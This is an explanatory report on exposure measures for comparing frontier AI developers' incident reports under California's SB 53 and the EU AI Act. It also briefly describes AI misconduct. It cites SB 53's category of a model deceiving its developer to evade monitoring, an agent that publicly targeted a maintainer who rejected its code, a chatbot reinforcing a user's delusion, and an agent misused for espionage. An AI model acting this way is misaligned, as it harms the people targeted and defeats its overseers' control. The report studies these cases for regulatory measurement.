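# Exposure measures for comparing frontier AI developers' incident reports

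## What an exposure denominator does

An exposure denominator is the amount of activity that analysts divide an incident count by to get a rate. Road-safety agencies divide crashes by miles driven, and aviation authorities divide accidents by flights or flight hours. AI has no agreed equivalent, which matters now that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report certain incidents to public authorities.

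Suppose that over one year a developer reports ten incidents and a competitor reports two. The competitor may run safer systems, it may have far fewer customers, or it may have had thirty incidents and noticed or disclosed only two. The two counts alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

### Reports, exposure and rates

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, defines a rate as the count of observed harms (the numerator) divided by the total number of opportunities for those harms to occur (the denominator). The quantity in the denominator is usually called exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". An incident rate is then the number of incidents per unit of exposure over a stated period, such as incidents per billion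 queries in a year.

Regulators cannot observe that rate directly, because what reaches them is reports. A raw count of reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, mixes the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and the propensity of people to notice and report the harm. Written as a product:

expected reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that a developer in fact reports an incident that occurred and was reportable. It has at least two parts, since the developer must first detect the incident and then file the report. Dividing both sides by exposure gives:

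expected reports per unit of exposure = incidents per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Dividing by exposure therefore leaves the other two factors multiplied together, so a low reported rate may come from a safe system or from a developer that overlooks or withholds most of its incidents.

Suppose the first developer's models answer 1 billion queries in the year and the competitor's answer 100 million. The reported rates are then 10 and 20 incidents per billion queries, so the company with fewer reports has the worse rate. If the larger developer reports only half of its incidents and the competitor reports all of them, the true rates are equal, at 20 per billion. If instead the competitor reports half and the larger developer reports all, the competitor's true rate is 40 per billion, four times the larger developer's. Exposure data cannot show which of these is the case.

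The difficulty is smaller when one developer is compared with itself over time. If the reporting probability stays constant from year to year, it cancels out of the comparison, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. However, a new law or a better monitoring system can change that probability within a single company. In a comparison between two developers, it cancels only if both detect and disclose incidents equally well.

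The word "expected" also matters because counts this small vary widely by chance. If incidents occur independently, a developer that averages two reports a year will file none in about one year out of seven, and a count of two in a given year is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 a year. Chance alone could explain the difference in rates in the invented example.

### What there is to count

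A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical values. Training sets those values, and the model then runs each time someone uses it. Developers do the computation for both in their data centres. Their deployed compute is the hardware they use to run models rather than train them.

A query is one request that a person or program sends to a model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. An active user is a person or account that used a service at least once in a stated period. Other companies build on a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send queries. An API customer pays by use and may serve millions of people whom the developer never counts as users. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line.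 An agent-hour is one hour of running time of one agent. Developers also use their own models in research, testing and training, and incidents can happen during this internal use without involving a customer.

The same task can count for little on one of these measures and a lot on another. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a large piece of software and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe each count as one active user, but the programmer's request may require hundreds of queries, millions of tokens and several agent-hours.

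### Why the unit matters

Aviation has long had good data on both hours flown and departures, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking because danger is concentrated near the ground. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers 31 fatal accidents worldwide from 2016 to 2025. Landing takes about 1% of the time of a 90-minute flight and accounts for 35% of the fatal accidents, while cruise takes 57% of the time and accounts for 10%. An article hosted by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports that of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 through 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency arose. It concludes that a passenger's risk of death on a flight is essentially independent of the flight's length.

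A carrier with long routes accumulates many hours in which little goes wrong, while a carrier with short routes makes more take-offs and landings in the same number of hours. The table compares two groups of US carriers from 2002 to 2011. Commuter carriers fly small aircraft on a schedule, and nonscheduled carriers fly larger aircraft, including on charter flights. The yearly figures for the nonscheduled carriers come from the *Aviation Statistical Reports* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents and publishes a matching series for the commuter carriers. The ten-year sums and rates are calculated from those figures.

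| 2002–2011 | Nonscheduled large carriers | Commuter carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 50 | 44 |
| Flight hours | 5.74 million | 3.00 million |
| Departures | 1.91 million | 5.62 million |
| Average flight | 3.0 hours | 32 minutes |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 2.62 | 0.78 |

The commuter carriers had about 1.7 times as many accidents per flight hour as the nonscheduled carriers, but the nonscheduled carriers had more than three times as many per departure. With 50 and 44 accidents, chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The ranking reverses only because the nonscheduled flights lasted 5.6 times as long on average, and changing the unit shifts the comparison by exactly that factor.

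The table does not show which group is safer, since the two also differ in aircraft, crews and routes. The right denominator depends on how the incident comes about. Departures are better for accidents at take-off and landing, because each flight has one take-off and one landing, however long it lasts. Hours would be better for a hazard that builds up with time in the air, such as crew fatigue.

### Autonomous vehicles

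Among AI systems, self-driving cars come closest to aviation. Santoro calls them the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist, because crashes, injuries, miles driven, vehicles in operation and hours of autonomous driving are all visible. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year, with penalties for noncompliance. An analyst can therefore compare companies by collisions per mile.

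Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the Californian records to test how well press reports can substitute for mandatory ones. For January 2019 to February 2025, they compared the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the number of collisions on file at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The database is public and crowdsourced, and captures mainly what the media cover. It never showed more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

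They then sorted every month into one of six phases, ranging from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", once using the press data and once using the DMV data. The two labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the excess over chance agreement by the largest possible excess, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The result is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

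That is almost no agreement, though some of the disagreement was unavoidable. In the press data, 46 months fell in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, but none could in the DMV data, because California had at least one collision every month. In the remaining 39 months, the labels matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance (both figures follow from the published percentages), which is better but still poor. The press data also had a wider scope and included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap as 85 months, but their dates span only 74, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

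Kappa here measures agreement between the labels given to each month. The comparison supports the conclusion that when journalists' interest decides what enters a record, changes in that record carry very little information about changes in actual collisions. In terms of the rate identity, the reporting probability was low and unstable. The comparison is not evidence about which companies under-report or how complete a developer's mandatory reports are. The study treats the DMV record as the closest thing to the truth and does not audit it.

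Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage figures, which cover December 2020 to November 2024, to compare trends in incident counts and rates. Raw counts were flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. They read this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents observed. However, their test gives a p-value of 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time if the rate had not changed, so the decline may be real but could also be due to chance.

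They also tried reading the press record as an informed expert would, without the DMV data. They could tell from the places and companies named in the reports when Waymo began to appear, when Cruise expanded and when Cruise withdrew. They acknowledge that these are changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. The vehicles' footprint had grown roughly a hundredfold over the decade, so a count of incidents is mostly a crude measure of exposure.

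### Fields without a denominator

Santoro argued more broadly in April 2026 that nearly every other AI field lacks an exposure denominator like the one self-driving cars have. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the synthetic files that people generate, the people who see them, or the settings in which they could do harm, but nobody keeps a register of any of these. Abraham and colleagues faced this problem, so they used stars, a kind of bookmark on the software site GitHub, as a stand-in for exposure. They counted the stars that eight open-source deepfake projects had collected, giving older stars less weight. They accept that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools rather than risk per use.

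In hiring, the obstacle is that employers have no duty to disclose the individual decisions that AI shapes. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but that doesn't show how many decisions AI shapes.

He treats medicine as the hardest case and considers three units for it:

- A model inference is any output of the system, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. This captures all the activity, but one hospital stay can produce hundreds of inferences, and current records cannot trace a patient's outcome to one of them.
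- An AI-assisted clinical decision is a documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records do not flag such decisions today, though better logging could fix that.
- A patient encounter involving AI is any clinical encounter in which a system is active in some capacity. Hospitals could approximate this number most easily, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis.

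The same set of harms yields a different rate under each unit, and Santoro adds that each unit implies a different view of where responsibility lies. He also notes that even an accurate rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not show whether the AI caused them, because that requires a comparison with unassisted care.

Santoro came to the subject as an adviser to the project on incident phases that involves the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, the organisations behind the study by Abraham and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. He slightly overstates his case in calling a numerator without a denominator uninterpretable, because one catastrophic incident matters whatever the rate, and a count is still the right measure of total harm. Mengesha and colleagues add that total harm can grow while harm per use falls, as they estimate it did for chatbot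 conversations about self-harm. But Santoro's argument holds for comparing developers of very different size, and his medical example applies almost directly, since an inference in his sense is close to a query.

### Five tests for a denominator

These precedents suggest five tests for any candidate measure of exposure in frontier AI.

1. Incidents of the type in question rise in proportion to it. If exposure doubles and nothing else changes, incidents should roughly double. Departures pass this test for landing accidents, and flight hours fail it. Deliberate misuse is awkward here, because attackers do not declare their activity; Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

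2. It covers the same systems, places and period as the reports. Miles driven in California are no denominator for a crash in Arizona. The Californian mileage data that Abraham and colleagues used begin only in December 2020, so their phases for earlier years rest on raw counts.

3. Developers define it alike. US aviation shows what a shift in definition can do. In March 1997 scheduled passenger aircraft with ten or more seats left the commuter category. Between 1996 and 1998, the NTSB figures show, commuter accidents fell from 11 to 8 while the rate per 100,000 flight hours rose from 0.4 to 2.3. Most of that rise presumably reflects the departure of the larger aircraft, which took the bulk of the category's flight hours with them.

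4. Outsiders can check it. Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence by this standard. A direct reading from an authoritative source comes first, then an estimate pieced together from partial sources, then a range from experts; where the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, they decline to estimate. Even aviation falls short in places. For charters and air taxis on small aircraft, the NTSB relies on flight hours that the Federal Aviation Administration estimates from a survey, and it has no figure for departures at all.

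5. It is hard to inflate. A larger denominator lowers the rate, so a developer that knows how a regulator will calculate the rate has a reason to pad it. An airline that flew empty aircraft to improve its record would pay for fuel and crew, and would risk another accident with every landing. Automated test messages to a model cost far less and put almost nothing at risk.

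## What the incident laws count, and what gives rise to each type

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report different kinds of events. Most of SB 53's definition concerns extreme events, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage. The EU AI Act's definition starts at serious harm to one person's health. To choose a denominator for an event, an analyst has to know which activity could have produced it, but neither law provides a systematic record of that activity.

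### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards that total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have extra duties, but every frontier developer must report incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

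- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical values that training sets), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

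A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
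- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that was already public in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The thresholds therefore differ widely. One injured person is enough if stolen weights or a loss of control caused the injury, and deception of the developer requires no injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, on the most natural reading, requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A count of two critical safety incidents could therefore mean two mass-casualty attacks or two cases in which a model misled its developer and nobody was hurt. The statute's definitions also don't include "loss of control", so developers have to decide for themselves what counts as one.

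The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025, lists amendments that narrowed some of the bill's incident categories to events that actually result in harm. Events that meet the final definition should be rare, and most developers will probably file no reports in most years. A count of zero is weak evidence of safety because counts this small vary so much by chance.

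### What California collects and publishes

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both limits start at discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report.

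The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires four pieces of information:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain description;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Only the fourth item concerns exposure. It separates a developer's own activity from its customers', but a report need not include the number of queries, users or agents involved, or how much the developer used the model in the period.

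Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The statute does not require a breakdown by type of incident, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law. However good the exposure data become, outsiders will therefore be unable to calculate a named developer's incident rate per unit of exposure unless the developer publishes its own incident count.

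The state's total could also become incomplete. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply by following that instead. The federal document need not require any reports to California. If one developer switched to the federal standards and another did not, the Californian count might fall only because the first developer was sending its reports elsewhere.

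### The EU's serious incidents

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving one, counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives them as follows:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
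- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no casualty or monetary threshold, so it covers many events that SB 53 leaves out, but it also leaves room for judgement about what is "serious". Two developers could classify similar events differently, and an analyst could mistake the result for a difference in safety.

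The same definition applies to two separate reporting duties. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A frontier developer whose model is in the systemic-risk class always has the first duty, but it has the second only if it also supplies a high-risk system under its own name.

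| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
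| Main recipient | Cal OES | The Commission's AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |

### General-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. Until then, two developers with similar incidents may owe different reports because one relies on an older model.

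Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Under Commitment 9, signatories track, document and report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and says that signatories must update their reports and keep them for at least five years. Developers can comply in other ways, so the code does not guarantee a uniform record across the industry.

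The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a set of fields for the information that Commitment 9 requires. The entry mentions no field for the volume of use, but it is brief, so the template may still include one. act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make providers somewhat more willing to file.

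The code asks for something close to an exposure figure in its Model Documentation Form, which covers energy and compute usage for both training and inference (running a finished model). Signatories give the form to the AI Office on request, separately from any incident report. To calculate a rate, the AI Office would need both documents and would have to match them by model and period.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 delay

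The deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) allows an incomplete first report when this is needed to report quickly. Providers report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, and national authorities must then notify the Commission immediately. The Commission should therefore have a record for the whole EU, but Article 73 does not require it to publish a count.

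Article 73 reports will omit some serious incidents by design. For AI in medical devices, and for certain providers whose sector already has equivalent reporting rules, they cover only infringements of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are reported through the sector's own channels. An analyst who wanted all serious incidents involving one developer's model would have to combine several registers and remove the duplicates.

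The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, has postponed most of this. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules that classify systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The Omnibus did not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

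The guidance for Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) published only a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The draft expressly excludes reports on general-purpose models, so even a final version would not settle what Article 55(1)(c) requires.

Neither SB 53 nor the text of Articles 55(1)(c) and 73 requires a developer to state its volume of use when it reports an incident. In May 2026, Cal OES's page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explained how to file a report but did not list the number received.

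### Six ways an incident can arise

The legal categories mostly describe outcomes, apart from SB 53's item on internal use. A death can follow from a conversation with a chatbot, a stolen model or a faulty medical product, and each needs a different denominator. The table therefore sorts reportable events by the activity that leads to them.

| Type of incident | Activity in which it arises | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 3(49) |
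|---|---|---|---|
| A person harmed in conversation | People talking to a chatbot | Hardly ever reportable | Death or serious harm to health |
| Deliberate misuse by an account holder | Requests made for a harmful purpose | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Any of the four outcomes |
| An agent exceeding its authority | Agents working with tools | Injury from loss of control, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer | Any of the four outcomes |
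| Theft of weights | Storing weights and giving people and machines access to them | Death or bodily injury must result | One of the four outcomes must follow |
| Failure in a customer's product | The customer's own operations, such as treating patients or assessing loans | Injury from loss of control, or catastrophic harm | Any of the four outcomes |
| Conduct during internal use | The developer's research, testing and training | Any category, and the report must mention internal use | Uncertain before a model is on the market |

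Some events fit more than one row. For example, if an agent exceeds its authority during the developer's own research, the event belongs under internal use, because customers' activity did not create the opportunity for it. By the same reasoning, a fault that arises in a customer's medical software belongs with that product, even if the person harmed was typing into a chat window at the time.

**Conversation.** People can be exposed to harm by talking with a chatbot, often over many sessions. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months is exposed differently from several hundred people who each ask one question, even if the total number of messages is the same. SB 53 would rarely cover harm from ordinary conversation, because such conversation involves neither weapons assistance nor the other conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act, a single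 death could be reportable if the chatbot directly or indirectly led to it.

**Misuse.** Only a tiny share of requests may have a harmful purpose. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a Chinese-linked group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The relevant exposure is the number of misuse attempts, which no developer can fully observe. Total traffic is a poor substitute if attackers favour whichever service has the weakest checks. California's definition is also narrow here. A cyberattack falls under its autonomous-conduct clause only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that people directed closely could do $1 billion of damage and still not qualify under that clause.

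**Agents.** An agent can exceed its authority only while it is running and has some means of acting, such as an email account or a command line, so the risk depends on how long it runs and what permissions its operator has granted. Gomez and colleagues examine a case in which a coding agent researched a software maintainer and publicly targeted him after he rejected its proposed change. Nobody has identified the operator or the underlying model, so the incident cannot enter any developer's count. In its published answers on the AI Act, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, so agent incidents have no category of their own in the European record.

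The opportunity to steal a model's weights depends on how many copies exist, where the developer keeps them and who can reach them, not on how much the model is used. For example, putting a new copy in a poorly protected data centre could make theft much more likely with no change in use. A thief may also run the stolen model for months before anyone is hurt, and the developer can't see that use or count it in its usage statistics.

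This shows a weakness in California's harm requirement. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see that its weights are gone but be unable to see what happens afterwards. They quote California's category as also covering property damage, and cite section 1107, which opens the law's whistleblower chapter. But the definition that governs developers' reports is in a different code and covers only death or bodily injury.

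**Customers' products.** Customers' counts of patients, applicants or transactions usually measure exposure better than the developer's count of API queries, because one loan decision may take a single query or fifty. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that an indirect link to the harm is enough under the draft guidance, so a wrong medical analysis is reportable even if the harm came only after a clinician acted on it.

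Article 73 requires the provider of the high-risk system to report, and that provider will often be a customer of the company that trained the model. If the model has systemic risk, its developer may also have to report the same event to the AI Office. A comparison of developers needs a rule for counting these reports, or a company with conscientious customers could appear to have more incidents than a rival whose customers report little.

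**Internal use.** A developer's own researchers may run a model for months before release, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. Figures for paying users exclude this activity. SB 53 clearly covers it, and internal monitoring might well catch a model deceiving its developer. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential.

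European law is less clear about internal incidents. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, providers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a systemic-risk model. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A recital helps interpret the law but does not create a duty by itself. The most likely reading is that internal incidents with a released model are reportable, but many incidents with an unreleased one are not. If so, a developer that tests its models internally for longer before release could have more incidents that are left out of the European count.

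### Harm that builds up across a population

Sorting incidents by activity still assumes that harms occur as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues argue that some of the most widespread harms are instead "standing conditions", meaning continuing harms of low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Examples include emotional dependence on chatbots and gradual manipulation.

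Their evidence comes from a desk exercise. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international attention, applied them to ten documented cases, and varied the facts to see when the result changed. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well for psychological harm and sexualised deepfakes, where the individual cases looked too minor to escalate. Both qualified for escalation only after a further criterion allowed the assessors to group related cases.

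Ten cases are too few to estimate how often real incidents go unreported, and the exercise tested the researchers' own criteria, not a regulator's decisions. The scoring is also less certain than the results suggest. Escalation on severity requires level 4 on the researchers' scale, yet they acknowledge that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Their criticism of the laws does not depend on the scoring, though, because it is based on the laws' wording. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related cases.

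The criticism applies less to the AI Act than to SB 53. If a chatbot contributes to a hundred separate deaths, each can be a serious incident. Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for reporting a widespread infringement, which can involve harm to the collective interests of people in several member states. But a widespread infringement requires a breach of EU law, and this deadline applies only to high-risk systems. There is still no obvious place in the reports for harm that is minor in each case, or that nobody can trace to the chatbot in any individual case.

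The numerator of an incident rate can therefore be zero even when the harm is large, and the rate is then zero whether the denominator is queries, users or compute.

Grouping cases makes the harm visible again, but the count then depends on how the cases are grouped. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of the deepfake episode. A full day at that pace would be about 160,000 events if each image counts, or one event if the whole pattern does. The choice would change xAI's incident rate by a factor of about 160,000.

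Dividing reports by exposure also fails to correct for a developer's size when a law sets a fixed reporting threshold, because reports then don't rise in proportion to exposure. Suppose that chatbots contribute to serious injury in one user out of 10 million each year, whichever company runs them, and that a law requires a report once related cases exceed 50. A developer with 1 billion users would have about 100 cases and file one report. A developer with 100 million users would have about 10 and file none. Their users face the same risk, but the reported rates are one report per billion users and zero.

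Financial regulation offers a partial remedy. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms must group technology incidents that share a root cause. Its thresholds include a relative test (more than 10% of users) and an absolute one (more than 100,000 clients). The relative test treats large and small firms alike, while the absolute test covers incidents that harm a very large number of people but only a small share of a firm's users.

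Gomez and colleagues propose an approach closer to disease surveillance for standing conditions. Developers would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and report when the prevalence rises abnormally or crosses a set level. Prevalence is the share of a population in a given condition during a given period, so it already includes a denominator. The set level matters as much as the rise, because an alarm that responds only to change would miss a high but steady amount of harm among a developer's users.

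Some developers have already published figures of this kind. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. This figure does not establish that harm has already occurred, which is how Gomez and colleagues describe standing conditions. Some of those people would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, and the figure does not separate them from people whom the chatbot made worse.

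It also cannot be compared directly with the figure they cite from Anthropic, whose researchers examined 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to undermine a person's own judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000. The two companies measured different conditions, and OpenAI counted people while Anthropic counted conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and users average ten a week, up to 1% of users could be affected each week. The share would reach 1% only if every harmful conversation involved a different person, and it would be far lower if most of them involved the same heavy users.

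## Queries and tokens

Queries and tokens both measure how much work a developer's models do. Neither has a standard definition, so each company chooses what to count in the totals it publishes.

### Messages, conversations and calls

Companies use "query" and its near-synonyms for several different things. A message is a piece of text, an image or a recording that a person sends in a chat. A conversation is the whole thread of messages and replies, which may last a minute or several months. An API call is one request that software sends to a model. In company announcements, "prompt" usually means a single message, but engineers also use it for everything the model receives at once, including the developer's standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation.

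Users can easily confuse messages with conversations. In one of its surveys, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asks people to count messages rather than conversations. It explains that someone who replied once to the model's first answer has sent two messages.

The choice also affects statistics about what happens in chats. For an earlier paper on ChatGPT, OpenAI picked conversations at random and took one message from each. It now picks messages at random, which gives long conversations more weight, and acknowledges that some of the reported shares differ as a result. Suppose nine people each send one message, while a tenth sends 91 messages in a conversation where the model keeps encouraging a delusion. The problem then affects 10% of conversations and 91% of messages.

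Agents widen the gap between what a person sends and what a model receives. An agent works in a loop. The software around the model sends it the task, the model replies with an action such as opening a file, and the software carries out the action and sends back the result. Each pass is a separate call to the model, so a bug fix that takes 200 steps needs about 200 calls, even if the programmer sent only one message.

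Some agents now work for much longer than a single repair takes. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that continue working after the first instruction, handle recurring jobs and delegate some work to sub-agents. One message to such an agent could lead to weeks of calls.

The table gives invented figures for the earlier example of a recipe and a software repair. The person who wants the recipe also asks a follow-up question.

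| | Recipe | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Messages from the person | 2 | 1 |
| Calls to the model | 2 | 200 |
| New tokens | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens processed, including earlier text that the model reads again | 1,500 | 20.1 million |

The recipe requires more messages than the repair, but the repair requires 100 times as many calls and 13,400 times as many processed tokens.

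### Published query counts

The best-known message count for ChatGPT is more than a year old. In mid-2025 OpenAI said users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about the same number for mid-2025, based on an analysis of ChatGPT's consumer product by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* puts the volume at more than 3 billion a day by August 2025.

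A year later, 2.5 billion messages a day was still OpenAI's latest official figure, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a guide from a commercial vendor. Meanwhile, weekly users rose from about 700 million to more than 1 billion. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the daily total would now be about 3.6 to 4.3 billion. It could well be higher, because people tend to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which draws on a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts, found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Dividing 2026 incidents by the 2025 message count would therefore overstate ChatGPT's incident rate by around 40% from the growth in users alone.

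OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is more current, running to September 2026, but it consists of shares and rankings from a sample of messages. It covers only the plans that individuals manage (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Combined with a total number of messages, the shares would let an analyst compare harms from medical advice, for example, with the number of messages about health.

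Google publishes a great deal about use, but its closest figure to a query count is its number of searches. Samaa TV's *Is Google in trouble?* reports that Google handles around 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. It is increasingly hard to say whether these are queries to an AI model. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging traditional search with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions with a model.

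If every search counted, Google would have had about five times as many queries in 2025 as ChatGPT had messages, so the same number of incidents would give Google about one-fifth of ChatGPT's incident rate. Counting only messages to Google's Gemini app would require a figure that Google does not appear to publish. Google reported one billion users for the app in October 2026, but that number does not measure how much each person used it.

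### Harmful answers

Queries are a good unit for incidents in which each answer is a separate chance of harm. If a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose in one in a million answers about medicines, twice as many questions should produce about twice as many dangerous answers. Conversations are a better unit when the harm depends on earlier messages, such as when a model gradually comes to agree with a user's delusion. Neither works well for dependence that develops over months, because a person may open a new conversation every day.

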